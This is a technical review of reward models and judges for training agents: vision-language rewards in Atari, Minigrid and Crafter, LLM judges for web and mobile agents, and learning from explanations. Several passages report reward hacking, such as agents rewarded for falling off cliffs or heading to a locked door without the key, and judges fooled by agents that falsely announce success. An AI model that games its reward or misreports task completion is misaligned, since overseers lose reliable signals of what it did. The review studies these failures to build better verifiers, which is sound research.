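Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, measured the damage in three games with sparse rewards: *Montezuma's Revenge*; Minigrid, a grid of rooms where the agent has to visit objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent followed an expert's walkthrough one sentence at a time. A vision-language model turned the agent's behaviour and the current sentence into vectors, and the reward was their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. The Pixl2R version used only the latest image, while ELLM- used a stretch of the attempt.

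For comparison, other agents received an exploration bonus called DEIR, which rewards unfamiliar observations and does not use the walkthrough. The scores below combine success rates on the subtasks of each game. The last four rows show results with BiMI, the paper's remedy.

| Rewards used in training | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
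| Task reward and exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Task reward and Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Task reward and ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Averaged over the games, agents trained with the two plain language rewards performed 49% and 41% worse than agents trained with the exploration bonus. In every game, they did no better than agents trained with the task reward alone.

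The paper attributes this to two sources of false positives. The first, "state entanglement", occurs when instructions have similar wording but different outcomes. "Put the candle on the shelf" and "put the candle in the drawer" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close even though the results differ. The second, "composition insensitivity", occurs when the reward doesn't reflect whether the agent completed every step in the right order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high reward for only picking up the tool.

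To check for these problems, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of videos and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played the video backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, joined two tasks and swapped their order, or cut off the second half of the video. The models still gave many of these pairs high scores, although they had been trained on similar pairs as negative examples. During training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

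According to the paper, a reward model with a precision of 0.98 on held-out data can still leave the agent doing badly, because an agent in training gets into situations that the expert recordings don't contain. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only the Crafter models reached 0.98, and in Crafter, according to the paper, the fixed walkthrough also held agents back because it didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. The precision figure is also doubtful. The same table lists a recall (the share of successes accepted) of 0.97 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85, but with that recall, a precision of 0.98 would give an F1 of about 0.975.

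### A judge that gives partial credit

A vision-language model could give poor rewards for many reasons, so the researchers isolated false positives by replacing the model with programs that read the game's internal state. One program rewarded only the correct sub-goals but left out x% of them. Another rewarded all the sub-goals but also gave a small one-time bonus of 0.1 at each wrong location in a set covering x% of the map. The wrong bonuses hurt the agents more than the missing rewards did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because x% of a map contains many more places than x% of a short list of sub-goals.

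An earlier experiment gives clearer numbers. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, trained agents in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with a different exploration bonus, RND, and added simulated language rewards with varying strictness. (The 2024 paper prints the same results in its appendix, so they count as one experiment.)

| Language reward added to the exploration bonus | Learning speed | Runs that reached the goal |
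|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Complete matches only, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Half reward for partial matches, in the right order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches count, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| A trained model instead of a simulated one | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Learning speed here means the area under the learning curve. Under the most lenient rule, agents kept walking towards the exit to earn the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. Following the whole walkthrough would have earned more reward overall, but the agents rarely got far enough to find that out.

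The first row also serves as a test of false negatives, because having no language reward is like having a judge that rejects everything. The agent in that row learned three times as fast as one whose judge gave partial credit. But the lack of language rewards did little harm here because the exploration bonus was enough to solve all three rooms. An agent with neither the bonus nor language rewards never solved any of them, while one with perfect language rewards and no bonus always solved them, at a learning speed of 0.287.

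Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn conclude that earlier successes with language rewards were due in large part to weak comparisons. Their own results have limits too, since language rewards sped up learning in the easiest room and even perfect ones could steer the agent away from a shortcut. The exploring agent jumped straight to a rope, whereas the walkthrough's route went down a ladder and along a conveyor belt.

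### Why overestimates are dangerous

The 2024 paper also offers a theoretical argument, built on work by Cheng and colleagues from 2021. It treats the language reward as a guess $h(s)$ at how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The true maximum is $V^*(s)$. The agent's shortfall compared with the best policy then splits into two parts: one from imperfect learning and one, the bias, from the guesses. The bias is at most

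$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\left(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\right)\right]\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\tilde V^*$ is the maximum once the guesses are part of the reward, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of the guesses as it rises.

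The first sum adds up underestimates along the best policy's route, which is fixed. The second adds up overestimates along the agent's own route, which changes during training. If the guesses are low enough, the second sum is never positive and can be dropped from the bound. If some are too high, the agent can learn to seek out the overrated states, which increases the sum. In the candle task, a judge that overrates a candle on the shelf draws the agent back to the shelf.

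The argument assumes that a program can tell from the current state whether the agent has followed an instruction, and that a false reward always puts the agent further from its goal than the guess implies, because the agent must redo the step. It also compares only upper limits. Underestimates enlarge the first sum, and a higher limit on the shortfall doesn't prove that an agent learns more slowly. The older shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent finds it soon.

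### The BiMI remedy

BiMI, short for "binary mutual information", makes two changes to the reward. It replaces the similarity score with a single payment of up to 1 when the score passes a threshold. It then lowers the payment for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[\text{score} \geq \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\right)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of attempts at which instruction $l$ passed the threshold. If the model detects "put a candle in the drawer" at 60% of all steps, the detection is probably faulty, and the reward drops from 1 to 0.4.

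The researchers scored a set of correct matches and set the threshold so that 90% of them pass. This limits false negatives to about 10% on similar data, but it doesn't limit false positives, which depend on how highly the model scores mismatches.

BiMI raised the average score by 67% for Pixl2R and by 22% for ELLM-, but from a low starting point. On its own, it didn't beat the exploration bonus in any game. Combining the two clearly improved on exploration alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the score rose by more than half. In Minigrid the combination was about level with exploration alone, and in Crafter it remained well below. Crafter also exposed a flaw in the deduction for frequent rewards. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, but BiMI treats that repetition as a sign of error.

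### When missed successes do more damage

An earlier experiment on following instructions led to the opposite conclusion. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied a method that trains a judge, called a discriminator, alongside the agent. The discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's attempts from an expert's demonstrations, and the agent is rewarded for attempts that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

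The discriminator's training data labels everything the agent does as wrong. This causes little trouble at first, when the agent nearly always fails. Once the agent succeeds 80% of the time, 80% of the "wrong" examples are correct, and the discriminator can separate them from the expert's examples only by irrelevant differences in style.

To measure the effect, the researchers used the simulator's true reward to remove the agent's successes from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never saw that reward. The results below come from BabyAI tasks with 1/64 of the demonstrations that ordinary imitation learning needs to solve each task.

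| Task | All attempts labelled wrong | Successes removed | Swapped instructions and completion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The last column shows a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's attempts with a different, randomly chosen instruction, which the attempt almost certainly doesn't satisfy. For example, a successful candle attempt paired with "open the window" is a safe negative example. A second discriminator learns to recognise unfinished work, one of the distinctions that the vision-language rewards missed, from expert demonstrations that stop too early.

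The two findings are compatible because the settings differ in three ways. First, the agent in Huang and colleagues' games still received the true task reward at the end, so a missed bonus deprived it only of a hint, whereas in adversarial imitation the discriminator is the only source of reward. Second, the discriminator's false negatives are labels in its own training data, so they also make the discriminator less accurate. Third, these false negatives become more common as the agent improves, whereas the share of missing bonuses in the games was fixed.

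Like the second setting, GRPO with a judge's verdicts as the only reward punishes what the judge rejects. If two of eight candle attempts succeed and the judge wrongly rejects one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, and training makes its correct steps less likely. A program that discards rejected attempts and imitates the rest would lose only one good example.

### Errors that the agent can learn

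The pattern of the errors may matter more than their rate. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on mathematics or programming, where researchers can corrupt a reliable checker by a known amount. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) summarises work by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of the checker's verdicts did little damage.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) separately varied how often a checker rejected correct programs and how often it accepted wrong ones, using unit tests as the true measure of correctness. The best score during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.896 when the checker rejected half of the correct programs, and 0.878 when it accepted half of the wrong ones. With both rates at 50%, the checker's verdict is random, and the score was 0.781. Nearly all the settings used a single random seed, and according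 to the paper, the differences don't establish a general preference for precision or recall.

Systematic errors can do more harm, even when there are fewer of them at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were close to the right number. When the checker accepted such answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because every mistake pushed the model the same way. By the end, this one-sided checker accepted almost all of the model's wrong answers.

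An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low. Suppose the household judge wrongly accepts only one kind of failure, putting both candles on the shelf, and the untrained agent fails that way 2% of the time. The false-positive rate looks low. But putting candles on a shelf may be easier than opening a drawer first, and an agent that learns this during training can fail that way every time and still receive full reward.

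Systematic false negatives can mislead an agent as well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several kinds, in which judges rely too much on the last screenshot, overlook changes that leave no visible trace, or reject an irreversible action, such as a deletion, because no image confirms it. A judge of household tasks with the same weakness would reject attempts that end with a closed drawer, and the agent would learn to leave the drawer open.

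### How accurate the judges are

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four language-model agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the attempts for success, side effects and pointless repetition. Two people labelled each attempt in a subset, and they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

The most precise of the 12 judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successes. The least precise had a precision of 52.5%. On WebArena, the published counts imply that the GPT-4o judge accepted about 24% of failures and 89% of successes, for agents that succeeded 38% of the time. With an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 30%. The precision figures for SEAgent's judge also depend on how often its test agents succeeded.

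One recognisable pattern in the judges' errors was treating partly finished tasks as complete. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The equivalent error in a household task is accepting one candle when the user asked for two. Judges also believed agents that wrongly announced success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) likewise found that confident closing remarks swayed judges.

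The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite mistake and rejected many successful attempts. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. For a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Such rules can also reverse a ranking. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent had a higher success rate than the Qwen2.5-VL agent according to the experts (42.3% vs. 33.3%), but a lower one under the rules (25.6% vs. 29.5%).

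The best judges of 2026 accept far fewer failed attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier for web tasks. Like the judge in *SCOUT*, it writes its list of criteria before it sees the attempt. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the attempt with and without them to expose claims that the images don't support. *VeriCUA*'s verifier, like the VAGEN system described earlier, can also inspect files and databases on the computer.

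| Judge | Attempts | Failures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Web tasks | 45% or more |
| WebJudge | Web tasks | 22% or more |
| Universal Verifier | Web tasks | 1–8% |
| Single-pass judge | AndroidWorld | 15.4% |
| VeriCUA | AndroidWorld | 7.7% |
| Single-pass judge | OSWorld | 27.9% |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld | 13.9% |

The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, while the original versions of the two older web judges use GPT-4o and o4-mini, so better models may explain part of the difference. The Universal Verifier's false-positive rate also ranges from 1% to 8%, which matters when the agent rarely succeeds. If we assume that it accepts 90% of successes, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time, failures make up 9% of the rewarded attempts at a 1% false-positive rate and 44% at 8%.

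Judges' accuracy also varies with the tasks. In the study of mobile agents, which compared 30 judges on 931 attempts, the best judge for each of five benchmarks was right between 88.3% and 95.1% of the time. Choosing a judge by its results on other benchmarks lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points.

### Making a judge more cautious

The easiest remedy is to require more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts into a bowl. In each round, a video model generated 500 imagined attempts per task, a vision-language model picked out the successes, and the robot's policy imitated those together with its real successes. Caution makes sense here because the program discards rejected attempts, so a false negative wastes an example, while a false positive becomes a bad demonstration.

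In a hand-labelled sample of 40 attempts, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when it answered yes or no. The researchers then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false positives. The sample is so small that the true false-positive rate without the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. After two rounds, the trained policy had an average success rate of 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for imitating real successes alone. The researchers didn't test a policy trained without the threshold, so the threshold's contribution is unknown.

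Another remedy is to ask several judges. If three judges each accept 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 97% of successes and 2.8% of failures. Requiring all three to agree on success accepts only 0.1% of failures, but also only 73% of successes. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the share of rewarded attempts that failed drops from 50% to 21% with a majority vote and to about 1% when all three must agree.

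Real judges' errors are not independent, so the gains from voting are smaller. If every judge makes the same wrong assumption about what is inside a closed drawer, a vote won't correct it. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which has 272 labelled attempts at computer tasks, tested a unanimous vote among models with different prompts. The vote's "success" verdicts were right 89.8% of the time, and its "failure" verdicts 93.3%. For verdicts on single steps, the figures were 81.7% and 85.1%. Rosset and colleagues' verifier can also take a majority vote over parallel runs to reduce random variation.

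A judge can also decline to answer. VeriCUA accepts an attempt only if it has evidence for every requirement, and rejects it only if separate checks show that a requirement wasn't met. Otherwise it abstains. It decided 82% of attempts on AndroidWorld, and 95.1% of those decisions were correct. On OSWorld it decided 78%, and 88.7% were correct.

It is better for the training program to leave undecided attempts out of the group than to count them as failures, which would turn the successes among them into false negatives. The published rates imply that about half of the undecided attempts on OSWorld were successes, and that these were nearly all the successes VeriCUA failed to accept. However, leaving out the undecided attempts does not remove the failures that the judge accepted. By OSWorld's own tests, one in five of the attempts that VeriCUA accepted had failed, although some of these may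 be valid attempts that the tests wrongly rejected.

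## Does it help an agent to learn the reasons as well as the verdict?

A judge that rejects the candle attempt usually has a reason, but most training programs discard it. For example, SEAgent's judge wrote a correction for the first error in an attempt, but the agent received only the step number.

A verdict without a reason is compatible with many rules. An agent that learns only that step 19 was wrong could infer that this particular shelf is forbidden, that it should have kept holding the second candle, or that candles never belong on shelves. It would need more attempts to rule these out. If the agent can use the explanation "the instruction asks for both candles in the drawer", it can rule them out immediately.

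### Finding the odd one out

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether reasons help an agent learn, using a puzzle that is hard to learn from verdicts alone. An agent in a room with four objects has to choose the one that is unique in some respect. For example, one object might be green while the other three are purple. In every other respect, such as shape or texture, the objects come in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four to tell which difference counts. It receives a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for any other. The puzzle has a 2D version on a small grid and a 3D version in which the agent sees only part of the room at a time and has to remember the rest.

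Some agents also received sentences that a program generated from templates. When an agent approached an object, a sentence described the object's properties, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose an object, another sentence explained the verdict. The explanation for a correct choice might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped", while the explanation for a wrong choice listed the features that the chosen object shared with others.

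The agent doesn't read these sentences. It has an extra output that must produce them word by word from the agent's memory of the attempt, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \left(-\sum_{k} \log p(w_k \mid w_{<k}, m_t)\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $w_k$ is the $k$-th word of the sentence, $m_t$ is the content of the agent's memory, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.033 in most of the experiments. The second term is small only if the memory contains the information needed to predict the sentence, such as the fact that only one object had stripes. The part of the network that chooses actions uses the same memory, so the sentences influence behaviour only indirectly, and the agent doesn't need them after training.

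| Task | Reward only | Reward and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 29.5% | 92.7% |
| Learning to experiment, easy | 24.0% | 96.9% |
| Learning to experiment, hard | 24.6% | 90.5% |

Guessing among four objects succeeds 25% of the time, so the agents without explanations learned almost nothing in 3D. In 2D, they learned to solve the puzzle when the unique feature was an object's position, partly learned to when it was colour, and made little progress when it was shape or texture.

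The last two rows come from a harder task, in which the agent has to find out for itself what counts. Each episode has four rounds, and the same single dimension (colour, shape or texture) earns a reward in all of them. In the first three rounds the agent has a "magic wand" that can change one property of one object. It can, for instance, turn an object blue so that one object has a unique colour, choose that object, and see whether it gets a reward. In the final round, which is worth ten times as much, the wand doesn't work and a different object is unique in each dimension. The explanations in this task name the dimension that counts, but the agent can't copy the answer into its final choice because it has to predict the explanations and never sees them.

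Another experiment most closely resembles the candle example. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the reward which of the three mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only colour chose by colour 95.5% of the time. Those given only shape explanations chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those given only texture explanations chose by texture 86.2% of the time. The rewards were the same in all four conditions, so the explanations determined which rule the agents learned.

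A household agent could face the same ambiguity. If the drawer is always the nearest container in its training tasks, "use the drawer" and "use the nearest container" earn the same rewards. The agent can tell the two rules apart only if an explanation mentions the drawer and not the distance.

### Which explanations worked

Lampinen and colleagues also varied the explanations to find out what made them useful. Agents that received sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what they were doing learned the 2D puzzle much more slowly and never learned to experiment. Another set of agents received sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms, which didn't help in any task, so predicting text isn't useful in itself. In hindsight relabelling, by contrast, even trajectories with the wrong instructions helped.

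Agents that received the explanations as an extra input did no better than agents without them, and agents that both read and predicted them did worse than those that only predicted them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input, and that an agent that does both can copy the explanation from input to output without learning anything about the task. These results may not apply to large language models, which can already read, an ability that self-distillation from critiques depends on.

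The difficulty of the task also mattered. Explanations sped up learning considerably when only shape and texture counted, but agents learned just as quickly without them when only position and colour did.

Other kinds of additional information were poor substitutes for explanations. All the agents in the main 2D experiment also learned to reconstruct the image they saw, which provides far more detail than a sentence, but those without explanations still did worse. Agents also didn't benefit from spending half of their training episodes on simpler tasks that taught the names of properties, such as choosing the red object. The explanations seem to have worked because they drew the agents' attention to the right feature when it mattered.

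Only the sentences that came after the choice gave reasons for a verdict, and when experiments tested them separately from the property descriptions, the results varied by task. In the 2D puzzle, agents could learn from either kind of sentence alone, but they learned faster from both together. In 3D, the property descriptions alone did about as well as both kinds together, while the reasons alone helped less, probably because the agent's main problem there was remembering objects it could no longer see. Much of the jump from 29.5% to 92.7% is therefore due to the descriptions. But on the hard version of the experimenting task, agents learned nothing without the reasons. These comparisons used only two runs for each kind of sentence.

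All the sentences came from a program that knew the right answer. A household robot's owner would provide fewer and less accurate explanations.

### A critic that can give its reasons

Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, used explanations in a very different way, with a separate critic between the language model's judgement and the agent. Their method has four steps:

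1. An agent that has learned from demonstrations attempts a set of tasks, and a program puts what it observes into words.
2. GPT-4 reads stretches of up to 20 steps and lists the steps that helped with the task.
3. A small language model with 770 million parameters trains on these lists until it can judge single steps. This is the critic.
4. The agent makes new attempts and trains to imitate the steps that the critic approves, together with the original demonstrations.

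In one of the paper's examples, the task is "put two candle in drawer". The agent closes a drawer at step 27 and puts a candle in another drawer at step 28. GPT-4 approves step 28 but not step 27. In the illustrative attempt, a good critic would reject step 19, so the step would be left out of the training data. The agent would get no penalty for it and no information about what was wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments; and Touchdown, where an agent follows directions through street photographs of Manhattan. The table shows the share of tasks completed in new environments, averaged over three runs.

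| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Also imitating actions that GPT-4 proposes | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Also imitating steps that the critic approves | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| The same, after one round in the new environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| The same, after two rounds | 76.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 wrote the same amount of text, about 100,000 tokens, for the second and third rows. It was more useful as a critic than as a source of actions, especially in ScienceWorld, where a typical state has about 1,900 possible actions. This supports Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is often easier than doing.

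The largest gains came when the critic approved steps in the test environments and the agent trained on those steps. The experiments have no control in which the agent imitates all its steps there without a critic, but the quality of the approvals clearly matters. When Llama 2 replaced GPT-4 as the source of labels, a manual check found that 68% of the steps it approved in ALFWorld were useless, compared with none of the 22 that GPT-4 approved. Agents trained with Llama 2's labels completed 56.0% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than agents trained on demonstrations alone.

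To add reasons to the critic's verdicts, Zhong and colleagues trained a second version. They asked GPT-4 to explain each approval, summarise what the agent was doing and suggest improvements. In the candle task, GPT-4 suggested not closing drawers unnecessarily. The new critic learned to produce verdicts with explanations, such as "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle from...". The table gives each critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

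| Critic | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 93.2 | 83.7 | 43.9 |
| Verdict with reasons | 92.0 | 82.5 | 42.5 |

Adding reasons barely changed the critic's accuracy, but before the agent imitated a step, a person could read the reasons to check why the critic had approved it.

These scores measure the small critic's agreement with GPT-4's labels, which are assumed to be correct. In Touchdown that agreement is low. If useful and useless steps were equally common in the test, a critic that approved everything would score about 67. In the hand check, 22 of GPT-4's 27 approvals in Touchdown were correct, so the small critic had probably failed to learn GPT-4's judgement there. The agents still improved by 2 to 6 points, and it isn't clear why such an unreliable critic helped them.

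The comparison also provides little evidence about whether reasons help an agent. Whichever critic approves the actions, the agent imitates them and never receives the explanations. Even the critic had little chance to benefit, because it writes "Yes" before the reason, so the reason can't change the verdict. The reasons could have improved the verdicts only by changing what the critic learned during training, and the scores show no sign of that.

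### Reasons written after trying the alternatives

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the agent itself on reasons. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes other actions, and the simulator carries them out and records the results. The agent's own language model then receives the expert's action, the alternatives and all the results, and explains why the expert's action was better.

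In the candle task, suppose the agent is holding the second candle and the expert puts it in the drawer. The agent proposes putting it on the shelf or opening another cabinet. After seeing all three results, the model might write, "The shelf would leave only one candle in the drawer, and the cabinet has nothing I need, so I should put this candle in the drawer." The agent then trains to produce this text followed by the expert's action:

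$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasons}} = -\sum \log p(c, a^* \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $c$ the explanation and $a^*$ the expert's action. No reward is necessary, so the method also works on websites that give no sign of whether the agent succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a method that uses the same kind of experience without any reasons. The agent first learns to predict what happens after each action, including its own bad ones, and then imitates the expert as usual:

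$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} = -\sum \log p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s'$ is the situation after action $a$. This teaches the agent that a candle put on the shelf ends up on the shelf, without any indication that this is undesirable.

They tested three language models on eight benchmarks. The results below are for the largest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, except for the search questions, where they are F1 scores for the answers.

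| Benchmark | Imitation only | Predicting results | Writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
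| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasons did better than prediction in 13, worse in nine, and equally well in two. The average gain was 6.5 points with reasons and 5.0 with prediction. More than half of that difference comes from TravelPlanner, where reasons added 13 to 15 points. An itinerary must satisfy several constraints at once, such as a budget, and a written comparison can show which one an alternative breaks. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that reasons help most when the agent's mistakes are errors of reasoning, and that prediction helps most when the environment follows regular patterns.

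On this evidence, the candle task belongs to the second group. The published percentages for ALFWorld's two-object tasks are consistent with a test set of 26 tasks. Across the three models combined, agents completed 62% of these tasks after imitation, 77% after learning to predict results and 76% after learning reasons. In unfamiliar rooms, the largest model completed 63.3% of all household tasks after imitation, 78.1% after learning to predict results and 72.7% after learning reasons. Most of the improvement in household tasks therefore seems to come from seeing the results of wrong actions, with or without an explanation.

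The comparison is inexact because prediction used more of the experience. In ALFWorld, the agent learned the results of eight alternatives per step but wrote reasons about at most three. But using more alternatives doesn't necessarily produce better reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that two to four worked best, partly because a larger set sometimes includes actions as good as the expert's, so the model has to explain a difference that doesn't exist.

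A more informative test varied what the model knew when it wrote its reasons. In one version, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. In another, the agent saw no reasons and used a standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to learn only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
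|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Reasons written without seeing alternatives | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preference for the expert's action, no reasons | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Reasons written after seeing the results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Reasons that the model made up without evidence were worse than no reasons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to reproduce invented facts in the explanations. For example, an agent might learn that using a drawer is the right action, but also learn to always write "the drawer is empty" first, whether or not it has looked.

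The preference training in the third row comes closest to giving a verdict without a reason. It did 5.1 points worse than training with reasons on WebShop and 2.4 points worse on ALFWorld, which suggests that the reasons help modestly. But the preference training became unstable and collapsed within tens of steps, and the table shows its best results before the collapse. A more stable way of learning from the same preferences might do as well as training with reasons.

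In *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees the expert's action and one of its own in random order, reasons about them without any written reasons to imitate, and earns a reward only for picking the expert's. Control experiments with fixed pairs and equal training time indicate that the gains come from this exercise and not from extra data or training. An agent may therefore benefit from having to work out reasons even if nobody supplies them. The reasons it writes may not be the ones that determine its choice.

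The benefit of written reasons remained after later reinforcement learning. With the same amount of GRPO training on ALFWorld, the largest model reached 93.8% when it was first trained by imitation and 98.5% when it was first trained on reasons, the same 4.7-point lead as before.

Because the model is prompted to justify the expert's action, a poor demonstration produces a persuasive argument for a poor action. The WebShop demonstrations came from people, and some were inefficient, so Zhang and colleagues kept only examples from attempts that could finish in fewer than 15 steps.

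### Agents that lose their feedback after training

In two other experiments, agents read explanations during training but no longer received them afterward. The same arrangement had failed for Lampinen and colleagues, but these agents received each sentence as a language-model vector that already captured some of its meaning.

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in BabyAI, an environment of coloured objects and doors. The agent learned from recordings of random behaviour to predict the next action from everything before it, including feedback. One kind of feedback explained why an action had no effect, such as a closed door in front of the agent. The other reported progress, such as completing part of the task by picking up the right object. In the main tests, a meaningless constant replaced the feedback.

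The table compares each agent with one that had only the instruction. The score is the average share of sub-goals completed, and the changes are in percentage points, averaged over eight kinds of task. "Unfamiliar" tasks involve, for example, a new combination of colour and object.

| What the agent received in training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Further change on familiar tasks with real feedback in the test |
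|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and both kinds of feedback | +4.3 | +2.4 | −7.2 |
| Instruction and explanations of failed actions | +5.6 | +2.1 | −10.0 |
| Instruction and progress reports | −1.3 | −2.2 | +4.2 |
| Both kinds of feedback, no instruction | +5.0 | +5.0 | −2.3 |

Explanations of failed actions helped on average, even though the agent no longer received them in the test, while progress reports did slight harm. The changes varied widely between kinds of task, from −24 to +15 points. Strangely, giving the agent real feedback in the test usually lowered its performance. McCallum and colleagues suspect that a trained agent triggers different feedback from the random behaviour in the recordings, so the sentences arrive in situations that the agent hasn't learned to handle.

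The agent in the last row never received the instruction, in training or in the test, yet it outscored the agent that did. Since it had no instruction to follow, it probably scored higher because it wasted fewer moves on walls and closed doors and completed more sub-goals by accident. The explanations of failed actions describe how the grid works and don't mention the task, so they may have helped the other agents in the same way. Similarly, telling a household agent "you can't put a candle in a closed drawer" would teach it how drawers work, but not which drawer its owner meant.

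Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a similar agent richer feedback in four environments, including ALFWorld. At each step, a program compared the agent's action with an expert's and generated a comment on the last action ("You seem to be heading away from the right route") and advice about the next one. Average performance was 37.95% without language, 47.81% with both kinds of feedback written from fixed templates, and 57.95% when GPT-4 rephrased the templates in many ways. Varying the wording thus seems to have improved performance as much as providing the information did.

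These figures overstate what the agents learned from the feedback, because they still received feedback during the test. GPT-4 wrote it while the agents were acting, with access to comparisons between their actions and the expert's, so the agents could often just follow the feedback. Agents trained on GPT-4's varied wording also had an advantage, since they were already familiar with its style.

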